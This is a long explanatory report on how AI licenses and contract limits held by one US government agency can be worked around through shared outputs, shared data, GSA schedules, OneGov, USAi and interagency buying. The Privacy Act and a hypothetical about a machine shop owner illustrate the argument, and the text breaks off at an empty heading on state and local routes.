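# How AI capabilities licensed to one government agency spread to others in the United States

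## What does it mean to license an AI model to one agency, and what can travel beyond it?

Government agencies in the United States use large AI models for work ranging from writing software to analyzing intelligence. Many of the models come from private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access with conditions attached. A contract may cover one agency but not another, or it may allow the study of foreign militaries but prohibit the surveillance of Americans. An agency-specific limit is a rule of this kind that lets one named agency use a model, tool or dataset, or restricts what that agency may do with it.

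Federal, state and local bodies also have many lawful ways to share software, records and finished analysis with each other, most of them older than any AI contract. Once an agency shares something, whether a limit on that agency still matters depends on what it shared and with whom.

### What an agency gets when it licenses a model

A license for a commercial AI model usually lets an agency use the model as a service. The model runs on servers that the vendor or a cloud company operates. Agency staff type questions or upload files and receive the model's answers. The agency seldom receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.

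The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for government buyers shows what a license can allow. It covers agencies that buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can order from. The customer may use Anthropic's services but may not duplicate or reverse engineer them, or resell them without Anthropic's approval. It loses access when the agreement ends. The customer keeps its inputs and owns the outputs, which are whatever the AI system produces in use, such as a summary, a match, a score or a report.

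Hosting gives a vendor some power to enforce its rules, though how much depends on where the model runs. Anthropic can suspend or cut off a customer that breaks its terms. But when an agency reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic cannot see what the customer typed or received. The company described an even weaker position in its dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it told a federal appeals court in an April 2026 filing that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it has no visibility into them and no "kill switch".

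Several parties set limits on how an agency may use a model. The vendor sets some of them in its usage policy, which states what customers may do with the model. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, customers may not use its models to make or suggest decisions to investigate or arrest someone, or to track people without their consent. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor these restrictions for certain government customers, so two agencies can use the same model under different rules. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions the company has made to let "carefully selected government agencies" use its model Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis.

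The buying agency can add its own rules, such as which employees may log in, which files they may upload and whether a person must check the result. The vendor can also forbid uses that the law allows. Statutes and the Constitution apply whatever the contract says, so a contract cannot make an unlawful use lawful.

### Tool, data and output

An agency other than the licensee can end up with the tool, the data that went into it, or its output. A limit on one doesn't necessarily apply to the others, though people often fail to distinguish them when they talk about an agency "having" an AI capability.

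Licensing an AI model to an agency gives that agency access to the model. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the National Security Agency would need a new agreement before it could use the service that OpenAI supplies to other parts of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The contract language that OpenAI has published contains no rule on whether the agency's staff may read a report that a colleague elsewhere in the department wrote with the service.

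Agencies can share data without sharing an AI model. Airline passengers give their names and birth dates to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) so that it can screen them before they fly. In May 2025 the TSA signed an agreement to share passenger information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) obtained the agreement through a lawsuit and reports that ICE stores the information in its own repository. The shared data include names and birth dates, according to a letter from members of Congress (Ramirez, Tlaib and colleagues, *Letter on oversight of TSA data sharing with ICE*). If a vendor had licensed a model to the TSA alone, ICE could not log in to it, but ICE would still hold the passenger records and could run them through any other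 software it had.

People can read an AI model's outputs without an account with the software that made them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, offers an example. It labels every intelligence product its AI generates "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) to warn readers where the product came from, according to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, quoted in Breaking Defense. He said no human takes part in the labeling or the dissemination.

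Contract terms also distinguish between using a model and receiving its output. Anthropic's usage policy applies to anyone who "submits inputs" to its products, and a person who only reads a finished report submits nothing. Its terms for GSA buyers leave it to the customer to judge whether outputs suit the purpose "before using or sharing" them, so the company expects customers to share outputs. The customer remains responsible for its own use of the model, but the wording does not, on its face, impose the same duties on someone who receives a report.

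### What counts as one agency

A license limited to one agency also depends on where that agency's boundary lies, and American law draws that boundary in more than one way. For personal information, the main boundary comes from the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal and amid alarm over government computers. Stuessy (2023) recounts in *The Privacy Act of 1974* that the congressional committees involved pointed to federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on American residents.

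Under the Privacy Act, an agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose a record about them, but a list of exceptions permits many disclosures without it. The most common, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), is the need-to-know exception, which lets the agency's own employees see a record if their duties require it. To send the record outside, the agency needs another ground, such as a routine use, which is a disclosure that it has announced in advance and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. A larger agency can therefore share a record more widely before it needs another ground.

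Congress defined "agency" broadly. The definition in the Act begins with "any Executive department", which, as APDU explains, means the Department of Homeland Security as a whole rather than Customs and Border Protection, one of its components. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) traces this choice to the debates of 1974, when legislators wanted the word to have its "broadest statutory meaning" so that records could pass between a department's offices. Their example was the Justice Department, whose components include the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Some judges, however, have let plaintiffs sue a component such as the FBI by name.

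Homeland Security has relied on the broad reading for almost two decades. Its components include the TSA, ICE, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service, which do very different work. As Secretary, Chertoff (2007) told all of them in *DHS Policy for Internal Information Exchange and Sharing* that they were one agency under the Privacy Act. The memo set a presumption "that information will be shared, not hoarded," though an employee still needed an authorized purpose, a security clearance where relevant, and safeguards. A footnote made the purpose test easy to meet by allowing an employee's duties to justify access to a whole category of information as well as a single item. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS/TSA 001 Transportation Security Enforcement Records* (2018), a public notice, takes the same approach, allowing TSA enforcement records to go to other components that need to know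 them.

The passenger agreement shows how far information can travel under the need-to-know exception. American Oversight cites reporting that the TSA shared information on more than 31,000 travelers, and that more than 800 immigration arrests followed. Government Executive's *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (2026) reports that when members of Congress asked about the practice in January 2026, the TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, replied that the agency was "within our authorities to share information within the Department of Homeland Security". McNeill also told them that the TSA does not send the information to ICE, which seems inconsistent with an agreement under which ICE stores it. The TSA cites an aviation security regulation as its authority, and it is fair to ask whether that regulation can support immigration arrests. But that question concerns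 the TSA's powers, not the need-to-know exception, under which the names had not left the agency.

Internal sharing is also harder for outsiders to see. An agency must log its disclosures and keep the log for at least five years, but APDU notes that this duty does not cover information shared internally. The public learned of the TSA's practice from press reports in December 2025, and learned of the written agreement only after American Oversight sued.

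ICE had a harder time getting records from another department. It asked the Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, for nearly 1.3 million taxpayer records. In November 2025, a court ruling stopped the tax agency from sharing taxpayers' addresses with ICE, according to FedScoop. The comparison is imperfect because tax records have their own strict confidentiality statute, but it suggests that a request across departments gives a court more to examine.

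An AI contract may set yet another boundary. In Anthropic's GSA terms, the customer is the "Ordering Activity" named in the order, which could be a single office or component. If only the TSA placed an order, ICE could not use the model under that order. But the two count as one agency under the Privacy Act, so ICE could receive what the TSA produced with the model if ICE staff needed the information for their work.

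### Federal, state and local government

State, county and city governments are separate from the federal government, with their own laws, records and elected leaders. ICE answers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but a city police chief does not, even when ICE and the city's police work on the same case.

The Privacy Act generally doesn't cover state and local bodies. The Department of Justice lists more than twenty rulings to that effect and notes that receiving federal money doesn't change this. In 2014, for instance, a court found that housing authorities with federal subsidies were not agencies under the Act. There are narrow exceptions that apply at every level of government, including some rules on when a government may demand a Social Security number and some on the computerized matching of records, chiefly to check who is eligible for federal benefits.

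The Act can apply more readily to a private contractor than to a police department. In a 1993 case, nobody disputed that General Electric counted as an agency when it ran a laboratory for the Department of Energy, because it had agreed by contract to comply with the Act and worked under the department's supervision. A city that receives a federal report has usually made no such agreement.

The Act therefore governs a federal agency's decision to send a record to a city, but generally not what the city does with it afterward. State law may restrict the city, as may any conditions the federal agency set when it sent the record. The same is true of a fusion center, a state or local office that shares intelligence across levels of government with support from Homeland Security.

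### A hypothetical case

Suppose an analyst at the Defense Department is studying a foreign company that buys aircraft parts for a hostile military. The department has licensed an AI model for foreign intelligence analysis. The license covers the analyst's unit and rules out domestic surveillance of US persons, which broadly means US citizens and permanent residents. The analyst uploads shipping and payment records and asks for a summary. The model's draft links the company to a US citizen who owns a machine shop in an American city. The analyst edits the draft, leaves the owner's name in and files the report.

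Homeland Security has no license for the model, but it learns of the report and asks for a copy because the smuggling of parts falls within its work. It then sends the report to a fusion center in the owner's state, where an officer passes it to the city police. The police begin to watch the shop, and one evening they stop the owner's car.

Agencies already do, or plan to do, something like each step up to the report. Before the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, Anthropic said that the department and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis and other work. In April 2026, the Central Intelligence Agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help its analysts draft key judgments (Defense One, 2026). By then the agency had produced a report with no human author, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence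 report written without humans* (2026).

In the hypothetical case, the model and the shipping records never leave the Defense Department, and nobody at Homeland Security, the fusion center or the police department has used the service. Only a report with a name in it has been passed on. The analyst wanted to understand a foreign company, but the police want to know what one resident of their city is doing, and a vendor with a policy like Anthropic's would not have let them use its model for that. The Privacy Act covers the Defense Department, where the report began, but not the police department that received it. The case raises the questions of whether anyone broke the license or the law and, if nobody did, what protection the ban on domestic surveillance gave the owner of the machine shop.

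## What do AI contracts say about who may use a model, and for what?

Whether anyone in the machine shop case broke the license depends on its exact wording, and companies and agencies seldom publish their contracts. OpenAI, however, posted what it called "the relevant language" of its Pentagon contract on February 28, 2026, a day after it agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. On March 2, after a public backlash, it added two clauses on surveillance. According to Axios' *Scoop*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had approached the Pentagon to rework the deal, and the two sides had agreed on the new wording but had not yet formally signed it.

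### The OpenAI agreement, phrase by phrase

The contract lets the Defense Department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". Under an "any lawful use" term like this one, the government may use a model for any legal purpose, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. Usually, the vendor lists forbidden uses and customers have to ask for exceptions. The same sentence of the contract requires the department to respect "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". That adds little, because a lawful purpose already complies with the law and the department sets its own operational requirements.

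The original text put some limits on intelligence work. Any handling of private information has to comply with legal authorities that include the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act; and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence agencies. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of private information about US persons, "as consistent with these authorities". However, "unconstrained" seems to allow monitoring under some constraint, and "private information" may not include data that anyone can buy. Axios concluded that the wording would have left location, web browsing and financial data from commercial brokers "up for grabs".

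The March amendment is stricter. It bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or nationals. OpenAI describes its own red line as *mass* domestic surveillance, but the new clause omits "mass", so on its face it prohibits deliberately tracking even a single American. The amendment also records the department's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", which deals with most of the problem over data brokers.

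The word "intentionally" still narrows the ban considerably. An analyst who asks the model to build a profile of an American breaks the rule, but one who asks about a foreign company and gets back a summary that names an American probably does not. The word is sensible because foreign intelligence regularly picks up information about Americans who talk to or trade with foreigners, and without it the ban would make much ordinary analysis a breach. But the ban probably doesn't cover the way the machine shop owner's name got into the report.

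The amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which can be read two ways. The parties may have agreed on a ban and noted that it fits the law. Or the ban may extend only as far as the law does, in which case the department promised only not to do what was already unlawful. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the department may not think it conceded much. The amendment's mention of purchased data favors the first reading, because the government has generally treated buying such data as lawful, and a ban that stopped at existing law would not have restricted it.

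The clause protects only US persons and nationals. Tourists, foreign students and people in the country unlawfully are usually neither, so the department could use the system to monitor them without breaching this clause.

OpenAI also argues that the contract locks in today's rules, so that later changes to surveillance law or Pentagon policy would not loosen it. The published text supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites a Pentagon directive on weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but names surveillance statutes and an executive order without specifying versions, and refers to "applicable" directives. A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress. Unpublished parts of the contract may freeze the surveillance rules.

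The department may not use the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it, and Congress has authorized some military support to police. The clause therefore prohibits roughly what the law already prohibits, and would probably allow more if Congress widened the exceptions.

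None of the published clauses restricts whom the department may share outputs with. The rule that comes closest says "any handling of private information" in intelligence work must comply with the listed authorities. Handling could well include passing on a report, and the procedures under Executive Order 12333 regulate when agencies may share information about Americans. But the clause does not restrict any sharing that those procedures allow.

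OpenAI says the department "affirmed" the exclusion of the National Security Agency and similar intelligence agencies, but the quoted clauses do not include this exclusion. According to Axios, Altman said lifting it would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step than a new agreement. A vendor may find it hard to enforce an agency-specific limit that exists only as an affirmation. It is also unclear which offices the affirmation covers, since the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own intelligence units.

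### How OpenAI defends the agreement

OpenAI's defense rests on more than the contract's wording. It says other AI companies have relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, while its own approach adds protections that the customer cannot simply ignore. The model runs only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI operates the safety software around it, including classifiers (programs that check for prohibited uses), which it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department violated the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. It also says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it.

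Critics questioned whether OpenAI's deal would protect civil liberties. They had a point about the first version, since OpenAI sought stronger language within days. Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday".

The technical protections also address some risks better than others. OpenAI runs the model only in the cloud chiefly to make it harder to put inside an autonomous weapon. This does little to prevent surveillance, which an agency can carry out from a data center. The classifiers and cleared staff matter more for surveillance, because they may give OpenAI some view of how the department uses the model. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no such view of its own models at the Pentagon. However, OpenAI's classifiers and staff can only check what happens in the system. For example, a request to summarize foreign shipping records is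 foreign intelligence work, and a classifier cannot detect that someone forwarded the summary to a fusion center a week later.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances about the same two subjects, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not accept restrictions from a supplier. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying. The government also ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports.

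In September 2025 Semafor reported, citing two unnamed senior administration officials, that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies because it would not make an exception to its restrictions on domestic surveillance. If the officials were right, the usage policy worked as Anthropic intended. But the contractors had to ask because they wanted to use the model themselves. If they had wanted only a report that another customer had already produced with it, Anthropic would have had no request to refuse.

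The government had made its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

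In that ruling the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This makes it harder to rely on vendors to enforce their own limits, because a vendor that can change a model or switch it off when a customer breaks the rules can also do so during a military operation. The Pentagon does not always object to some vendor influence, since OpenAI kept control of its safety software under its own agreement. Still, other vendors have now seen that holding out for a limit can hurt them.

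Other federal agencies can still buy Claude despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA expanded the discount agreement covering these purchases in October 2026.

### GSA's clause for many agencies

The Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic separately. GSA can set terms for many vendors at once, because a clause in its government-wide contracts applies to the agencies that order under them. In March 2026, soon after the break with Anthropic, GSA released a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001. It revised the draft in June and put a final version into effect on October 19. Most of the published analysis comes from law firms whose clients sell to the government, so it focuses more on the burdens for vendors than on what agencies might do with the models.

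GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The draft defined the government as "any entity authorized to obtain procurement services through GSA". Read literally, this definition would have given every such entity a license whenever one agency bought one. That might have included state and local governments, which can buy some technology through GSA. GSA may not have intended this, since other parts of the draft refer to the "ordering agency". But the standard wording would have given a vendor little basis for supplying one agency and not another.

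The draft also dealt directly with usage policies, providing that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA would not have required vendors to retrain their models, so a model could presumably have kept declining requests it had learned in training to decline. The same would not have applied to filters and instructions that the vendor had added around the model. The clause would take precedence over any conflicting vendor policies or commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described the result as overriding vendors' safety policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had objected to conditions that included "any lawful" purpose.

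A paragraph at the end of the draft allowed the parties to an individual order to revise the license by agreement, so a vendor with enough bargaining power might have negotiated its limits back in.

After strong objections from industry, GSA revised its proposed clause in June, dropping both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The new license was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order (quoted in Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). It covered only commercially available features that the work required, unless the order specified otherwise.

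This came close to being a standard agency-specific limit. Its protection would have depended on how the agency described the work. An order for help with foreign shipping records would exclude domestic policing, but an order for analytic support to a department's missions would exclude very little. Venable therefore advised AI providers concerned about how the government would use their systems to pay attention to the breadth of each order. It also warned that the license would automatically let the government's contractors use the model.

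The June license was still irrevocable. An agency that went beyond the scope of its order would have been using the model without permission, but the vendor probably could not have withdrawn the whole license in response. GSA also removed the parties' freedom to revise the clause in individual orders, so any change would now need the contracting officer's written authorization.

### The text in force since October

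GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that serves as policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Will describes many changes from the June draft but mentions none to the license, which suggests that GSA did not go back to "any lawful Government purpose". Confirming that the June limit survived word for word would require reading the clause itself.

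The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists contractor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements among the documents it overrides. This doesn't necessarily cancel a usage policy, because precedence matters only when two terms conflict, and a clause about safeguarding data may not address, for example, whether an agency can track people without their consent. A vendor could argue that its policy still applies to anything the clause doesn't address. An agency could reply that a policy forbidding the work described in the order conflicts with the license. With the March ban on refusals, the agency's argument would have been much stronger than the vendor's, but without it the vendor has a reasonable case.

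GSA's final clause also strengthens the government's power to stop using a model. The government can suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft let it suspend use until the vendor had addressed performance problems. If the government terminates for cause, the vendor may owe the costs of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The June draft had required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

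Civil liberties groups were fairly pleased with the final terms. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called them a significant improvement (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But Anex-Ries thought a remaining duty to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor".

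GSA's position on who owns outputs changed much less than its position on the license. Both the March and June drafts gave the government ownership of "Government Data," which included what an agency put into a model and what the model produced. According to Wiley, the final text excludes technical system information and the vendor's own background material from the definition of outputs. An ordinary summary or report fits neither exclusion. If the government owns a report, it does not need the vendor's permission to share it with others.

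The rules on data also make it harder for a vendor to find out what an agency is doing. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which let a vendor's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and gave the government access to a log of each time they did. Pullin and colleagues report that limits on human access remained in June. The final clause adds a definition of "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what its priorities are. GSA has good reason to protect this information, since a company that could read an agency's questions would learn a great deal about its investigations. But the March draft did not list checking for breaches of a usage policy as a reason to look at the data. A vendor under those terms would have to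 rely on automated checks or on someone else reporting a breach.

### What follows for an agency that never signed

GSA can bind companies that it never dealt with, because the main contractor has to pass terms of the clause on to its subcontractors, a practice that lawyers call flowdown. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft reached model developers and operators who might have no part in the main contract. Pullin and colleagues observe that some might not know they were supporting a federal contract. In comments on that draft, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause moves in that direction by requiring flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data.

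The obligations extend to the vendor's suppliers that handle the data, but not to other government offices that receive it. The March draft has no equivalent rule for an agency that sends an output to another agency, and the law firms that reviewed the later versions describe none. This is consistent with GSA's purpose in writing the clause, which was to protect the government's data from companies. A vendor that wanted receiving agencies to observe its limits would have to negotiate for that separately.

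Without such a term, the vendor has little recourse under ordinary contract law, because a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the Defense Department agrees not to use a model for domestic surveillance, the vendor cannot sue a city police department for breach if the police do so. It is less clear whether one federal agency's contract binds another. A federal contract is legally a contract with the United States, acting through one of its agencies, so a vendor might argue that Homeland Security shares the Defense Department's obligations. But the clauses that OpenAI has published concern the use of the AI system, and in the machine shop case Homeland Security never used it.

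The vendor can still complain to the agency that signed the contract, claim damages from it or, if the terms allow, end the contract. Before doing any of these, it has to discover what happened and show that the agency's own conduct broke a term. Damages compensate for a loss, and a vendor loses no money when the police watch a machine shop. Ending the contract would cut off every legitimate use of the model along with the one the vendor objected to, and it would not retrieve reports the agency had already sent out.

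The machine shop's owner is in a weaker position than the vendor to enforce the contract. Courts seldom let outsiders enforce a government contract unless the parties meant it to benefit those outsiders directly. An American whose name happened to appear in a report would struggle to show that, even if the contract banned surveilling Americans.

Everything in the machine shop case could probably happen without breaching a contract worded like OpenAI's. The analyst did not set out to watch an American, and the department shared a report rather than access to the model. But if the police read the report and asked the analyst to run the owner's name through the model and work out where the owner had been, that would be deliberate tracking of a US person. The Defense Department would break its contract by doing it, whoever had asked.

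## How can another agency obtain the same AI tool?

In the machine shop case, Homeland Security needed no license because it only wanted to read one report. If it had wanted to query the model, it would have needed access, and federal law offers several ways to get it. The new agency may have to sign its own agreement, work under another agency's agreement, or use a route that doesn't involve the vendor at all.

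### Orders through GSA

The simplest way for an agency to get a tool that another agency uses is to buy it. Agencies can order from the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalog of government-wide contracts, on terms that GSA has already negotiated. GSA added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the schedule in August 2025. Without the schedule, agencies would ordinarily have spent months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025).

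GSA has also negotiated discounts through OneGov, a program in which it bargains with software makers on behalf of the whole government. The first AI deals were almost free. ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year on the schedule, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Under the 2025 deal it paid $1 in total, as a GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were charging by usage instead, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. These were the main offers on November 25, 2026, according to GSA's *Buy SI* (GSA now calls AI "super intelligence"):

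| Product | Price | Offer ends | Who may buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI's Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

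The OpenAI deal has no minimum order and no platform fee. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that GSA has extended Google's 2025 price twice.

An agency that buys through OneGov accepts new terms, not those the vendor negotiated with another customer. Under the OpenAI deal, "each agency places and funds its own order", according to OpenAI's *A new offer for US government organizations*, and GSA says the deal includes its own AI terms. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance is part of its Pentagon contract, so it would not carry over to a Homeland Security order for ChatGPT through OneGov. Similarly, an ordinary order for Claude would not include the exception Anthropic made for selected agencies doing foreign intelligence analysis.

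The schedule makes it hard for a vendor to supply some agencies and not others. GSA's standard terms have long required a schedule contractor to accept orders from executive agencies but let it refuse everyone else. GSA directs buyers of Claude and ChatGPT to resellers, and where the reseller holds the contract, the requirement may not apply to the AI company itself. But a company that joined the schedule to sell to the Energy Department would still have a hard time keeping ICE from buying its product.

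GSA has a reasonable case for buying in bulk. Before OneGov, agencies negotiated separate contracts for the same software, which duplicated work and raised costs, a GSA spokesperson says in GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA’s OneGov Strategy Simplifies AI Buying for Agencies*. GSA estimates that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI deals covering roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure may overstate the savings, because agencies might have bought far fewer accounts at the old prices. Usage-based pricing also makes bills harder to predict, as the analyst firm Gartner warned in comments that Wilkinson cites. Still, the duplicated negotiations were wasteful, and they probably hurt small agencies with few contract lawyers the most.

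Low prices also removed a practical obstacle to the spread of these tools. An agency that had to find $191,000 had to explain what it wanted the software for, but one that pays $1, or pays nothing until an employee types a question, hardly has to.

### The shared platform, USAi

GSA also offers several companies' models through its own platform, USAi, which only federal agencies can use. It launched USAi in August 2025 as a free place for agencies to experiment, and in September 2026 it began charging a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs" (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

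Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, argued for USAi in October. He said agencies usually spend months on security approval and then run isolated pilots, with many "solving the same problems over and over". Through USAi, GSA handles the buying and testing once, so an agency's staff "can just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026).

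An agency that joins USAi probably inherits GSA's terms with the vendors. The pricing suggests that GSA buys the usage from the vendors and bills each agency for its share. If so, GSA's agreements set the rules, and the agency makes its own commitments to GSA. It is harder for a vendor to limit a single agency on USAi, because the vendor would need GSA's help even to know which agency had sent a request. GSA could apply such a limit easily, since it controls the accounts and Palmer is working to standardize the usage data that the platform collects. GSA could also give one agency a model and withhold it from another more easily through USAi than through many separate orders.

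### One agency buying for another

The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency pay another for goods or services. The head of the paying agency must decide that the order is in the government's interest and that a private company could not meet the need as conveniently or cheaply. The agency that fills the order can do the work itself or get it through a contract. Congress passed the law during the Depression to save money, and agencies still use it when one has equipment or expertise that another lacks.

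The Economy Act authorizes one agency to buy from another, so Homeland Security could pay the Defense Department to run an AI analysis, or the Defense Department could add Homeland Security staff to a contract it already holds. The existing terms should apply either way, because the Act does not widen a license. If Defense analysts run the model, they remain subject to their department's contract no matter who is paying. If Homeland Security staff get accounts under that contract, its scope has to be wide enough to include them.

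Officials have ignored the scope of a contract before. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Army had obtained interrogators for Iraq through the Interior Department, which ordered their services under a contract for information technology. The auditors found that the work fell outside the contract. Interior earned fees for handling such orders, and the Army needed people quickly, so neither had much reason to read the contract closely. The contractor was being paid and had no reason to object. An AI company that cared about the limits in its contract would be more likely to object, if it found out.

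### Department-wide agreements

Large departments increasingly sign one agreement with a software company and let all their offices order from it. In August 2025 the Army signed such an agreement with Palantir, whose software combines an agency's databases so that staff can search and analyze them together. The agreement, worth up to $10 billion over a maximum of ten years, replaced 75 separate contracts and lets other parts of the Defense Department order under it. In February 2026 Wired reported that Homeland Security had made its own agreement with Palantir, worth up to $1 billion, which lets agencies such as ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) order without a new round of competitive bidding.

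A component that orders under one of these agreements uses its general terms and adds a description of its own work. The general terms tend to be broad because the department negotiates them before it knows what every office will want. A vendor that wanted to exclude one component from using its software would have to say so at the start, when it is trying to win the whole department as a customer.

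Skipping competition also removes an occasion for review. When an agency asks companies to bid, it has to describe the system it wants, and outsiders can often read the description. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* that in October 2026 ICE canceled a new competition for its visa vetting system and chose to move the work onto Palantir's Foundry platform. Earlier problems with screening and data transfer were still unresolved. Moving to a platform the department already uses may well be cheaper, and it avoids the risk of building a new system. But visa vetting affects people who never dealt with the offices that first bought the platform.

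### Security approvals and shared code

Before an agency uses a cloud service, a senior official has to accept the service's security risks in a document called an authority to operate. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, lets agencies reuse each other's security assessments. Under a 2022 law, an agency should presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, although it can demand more if it shows a need. To "maximize savings", GSA tells agencies buying AI to rely on another agency's existing authority to operate.

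The presumption makes sense for security, because encryption works the same way whether the Forest Service or ICE is the customer, and one careful review probably finds more than dozens of hurried ones. However, the reviewers assess whether an intruder could get into the system, not whether the agency should use it on the people it has in mind. The reused approval also isn't a license, so it includes no terms of use and the agency still has to buy access, though it can do so sooner.

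Agencies must also share some of the software that they built or paid someone to build. The SHARE IT Act, which became law in December 2024, requires them to make custom-developed code available to other agencies, with exemptions that include classified code and national security systems. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, imposes a similar duty for custom AI code and models in active use, unless a law, a contract or a security risk prevents sharing.

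Both duties matter for tools that an agency makes itself, such as a program that scores visa applications, and for freely available models that a contractor has retrained on the agency's files. Neither covers commercial products such as Claude or ChatGPT. An agency that receives a covered tool gets a copy it can run without the maker, and it may face no terms unless the agency that sent the code attached some. A contractor that wants to prevent sharing has to negotiate a ban before it writes the code, since M-25-21 does not require agencies to share code when a contract forbids it.

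The receiving agency still has to follow OMB's rules on high-impact AI, which is AI used as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For such AI, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. These duties apply to whoever uses the AI, so in principle each new agency has to carry them out itself.

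### Routes to state and local governments

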